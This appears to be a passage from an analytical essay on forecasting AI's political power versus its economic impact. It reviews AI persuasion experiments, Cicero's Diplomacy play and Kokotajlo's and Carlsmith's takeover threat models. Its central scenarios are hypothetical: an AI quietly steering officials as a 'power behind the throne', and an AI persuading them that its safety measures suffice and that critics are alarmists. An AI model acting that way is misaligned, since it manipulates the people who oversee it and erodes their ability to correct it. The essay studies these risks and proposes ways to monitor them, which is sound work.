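During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching helped them little, if at all. When the researchers then made the AI wait about a minute and a half before each reply and write only about 50 words, as the debaters did, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

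The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from quantity. Without the limits, it averaged 294 words a message and about 37 checkable claims a conversation, compared with about 12 claims when it had to write like a person. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Under the goal-centred definition, writing quickly is a valid way to change somebody's mind, even if it is poor evidence of wisdom. Slowing the AI down removes an ability it would have in a real campaign.

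When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The experiment was also limited to text conversations between strangers, and it did not include experienced politicians or negotiators. A friend or a family doctor might have been more persuasive than any debater.

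### Changing minds, getting action and earning trust

Politicians usually need people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

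The methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes, but they increased signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A strategy that mixed all the others added 23.7 points. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and gained signatures mainly among people who did. Changing attitudes and getting supporters to act therefore seem to be partly separate skills, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

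AI also raised more money than human experts. In the comparison with those experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence. However, signing a petition takes little effort and giving away a few pence costs little, and no effect on a new donation was detectable about four and a half months later.

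Trust may be harder for AI to earn. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. People considered outreach by an AI chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a human, and more of a threat to their freedom to form opinions. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it. They had not talked to the chatbot, so the study doesn't show that they would have resisted its arguments. A campaign could perhaps persuade people by using AI and still damage its reputation.

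This evidence supports part of Patel's objection. AI can change a stranger's opinion for a while without acquiring any authority over that person. The evidence also doesn't solve the imagined office system's problem in the planning committee. A list of 37 facts may not help it much to work out what members want in return for their votes or whether they will keep their promises.

### Cicero's victories at Diplomacy

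The board game Diplomacy tests some of these skills. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and start with nearly equal forces. They make deals in private, which they are free to break, then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that combined a language model with a system for planning moves. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Cicero competed successfully against human players.

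*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concludes that Cicero could win most games of Diplomacy without having mastered communication or persuasion. To master them, it would have had to keep its messages consistent with its moves, discuss alliances as well as immediate tactics, and use conversation to persuade and deceive. Its victories probably owed a lot to moving its pieces well, so the game may not be the equal-start test of political ability that a defender of the goal-centred definition needs.

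Cicero is old by AI standards, and today's models write far better. But testers still need to examine how an agent won, because it can win a game that is supposed to require diplomacy by being better at something else. Patel also warns that games such as Diplomacy and Go reward strategic reasoning much more than real politics does. Diplomacy players, for example, never have to persuade their armies to obey.

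### Political power before economic growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI's political effects could come before its economic ones. Kokotajlo wanted to forecast the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The loss would probably be gradual, and could begin well before AI openly controlled anything.

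The argument is that faster economic growth and a point of no return may depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the whole economy, companies would have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. To take political control, an AI might need to persuade only a small number of people. Economic growth could therefore look normal until the point of no return had passed.

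Price could widen the gap between the two definitions. Replacing ordinary workers requires AI that costs less than they do, but one very capable AI could be the "power behind the throne" of a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day. That is about $42,000 an hour, far too much for any of the jobs in the 100-worker economy. Over a year it comes to $365 million, about 0.005% of American federal spending. The labour-centred definition's price limit makes it good at predicting wages, but would also exclude this AI.

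Kokotajlo also thinks AI might cause a point of no return without taking over a government. It might only have to convince officials that its safety measures work and that the people asking for more are alarmists. Some respected humans would presumably be saying this already, so the AI could just support them.

European colonialism is a historical precedent for gaining power before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European states controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. His conquest also supports Patel's view, since he depended on large numbers of indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Kokotajlo accepts that other historical analogies could support different conclusions.

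One objection is that there are many more ways to make money with AI than to take power with it, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably cause a point of no return. This is plausible if the 30% includes strategy and persuasion, but less so if it consists of bookkeeping and customer service. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know the order, and says the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. Companies might also release new AI products within months, so the economic warning would come sooner.

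Carlsmith lists abilities to watch instead of setting an economic threshold. The list covers scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war and politics. An AI has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of such tasks that would bring significant power in today's world. Meeting this definition doesn't require AGI, and many smaller systems working together could qualify.

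By this standard, AI could be dangerous without meeting either definition of AGI. But in addition to high ability, Carlsmith's conditions require the AI to make and carry out plans, and to understand what it would gain by having power over people. The persuasion experiments provide evidence about one item on the list, in one setting. They don't show that AI can choose whom to persuade, or use a series of small successes to gain control of an institution.

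Carlsmith admits that the list is imprecise and that the skills that bring power change with society. The list may also include systems that wouldn't be very threatening by themselves, which seems acceptable in an early warning. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean cognitive abilities such as planning and learning, and explicitly excludes achieving objectives. The argument for danger therefore doesn't assume that the most powerful person is the most intelligent.

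### Power through ordinary markets

Developers mostly make AI smarter by training it for valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at those tasks has little to do with gaining power. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and ambitions, but thinks automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" than one AI is to outthink everybody. If that happens, the labour-centred definition is also a good guide to political power, because the firms would first have to do a lot of paid work better or more cheaply than people.

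Patel is right that trust and authority take time to build, and a company can build them by selling reliable services. But Kokotajlo's scenario doesn't require people to accept an AI as their ruler. An adviser can use the authority of whoever takes the advice, which gets around both the law on who may hold office and voters' preference for a human. Routine administrative work can also lead to power. Stalin rose partly through a post that let him assign party jobs.

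The market and political routes could also reinforce each other. A firm with large profits can pay for lobbyists and campaigns, and an AI with influence over ministers can obtain contracts for its owner. The market route currently seems somewhat more likely to come first, because companies already make money from AI that does office work, while the evidence of AI's political skill comes mostly from short conversations with strangers. This comparison is only weak grounds for confidence, because an AI could persuade a few officials in private and leave little trace in public data.

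A forecaster who takes both routes seriously needs to watch more than wages and productivity. Governments could record how often officials ask AI for advice on important decisions and how often they overrule it. If officials began to overrule it less often, the advice might have improved or they might have stopped checking it. To find out which, a government could have some decisions made twice, once by officials who had seen the AI's advice and once by officials who hadn't.
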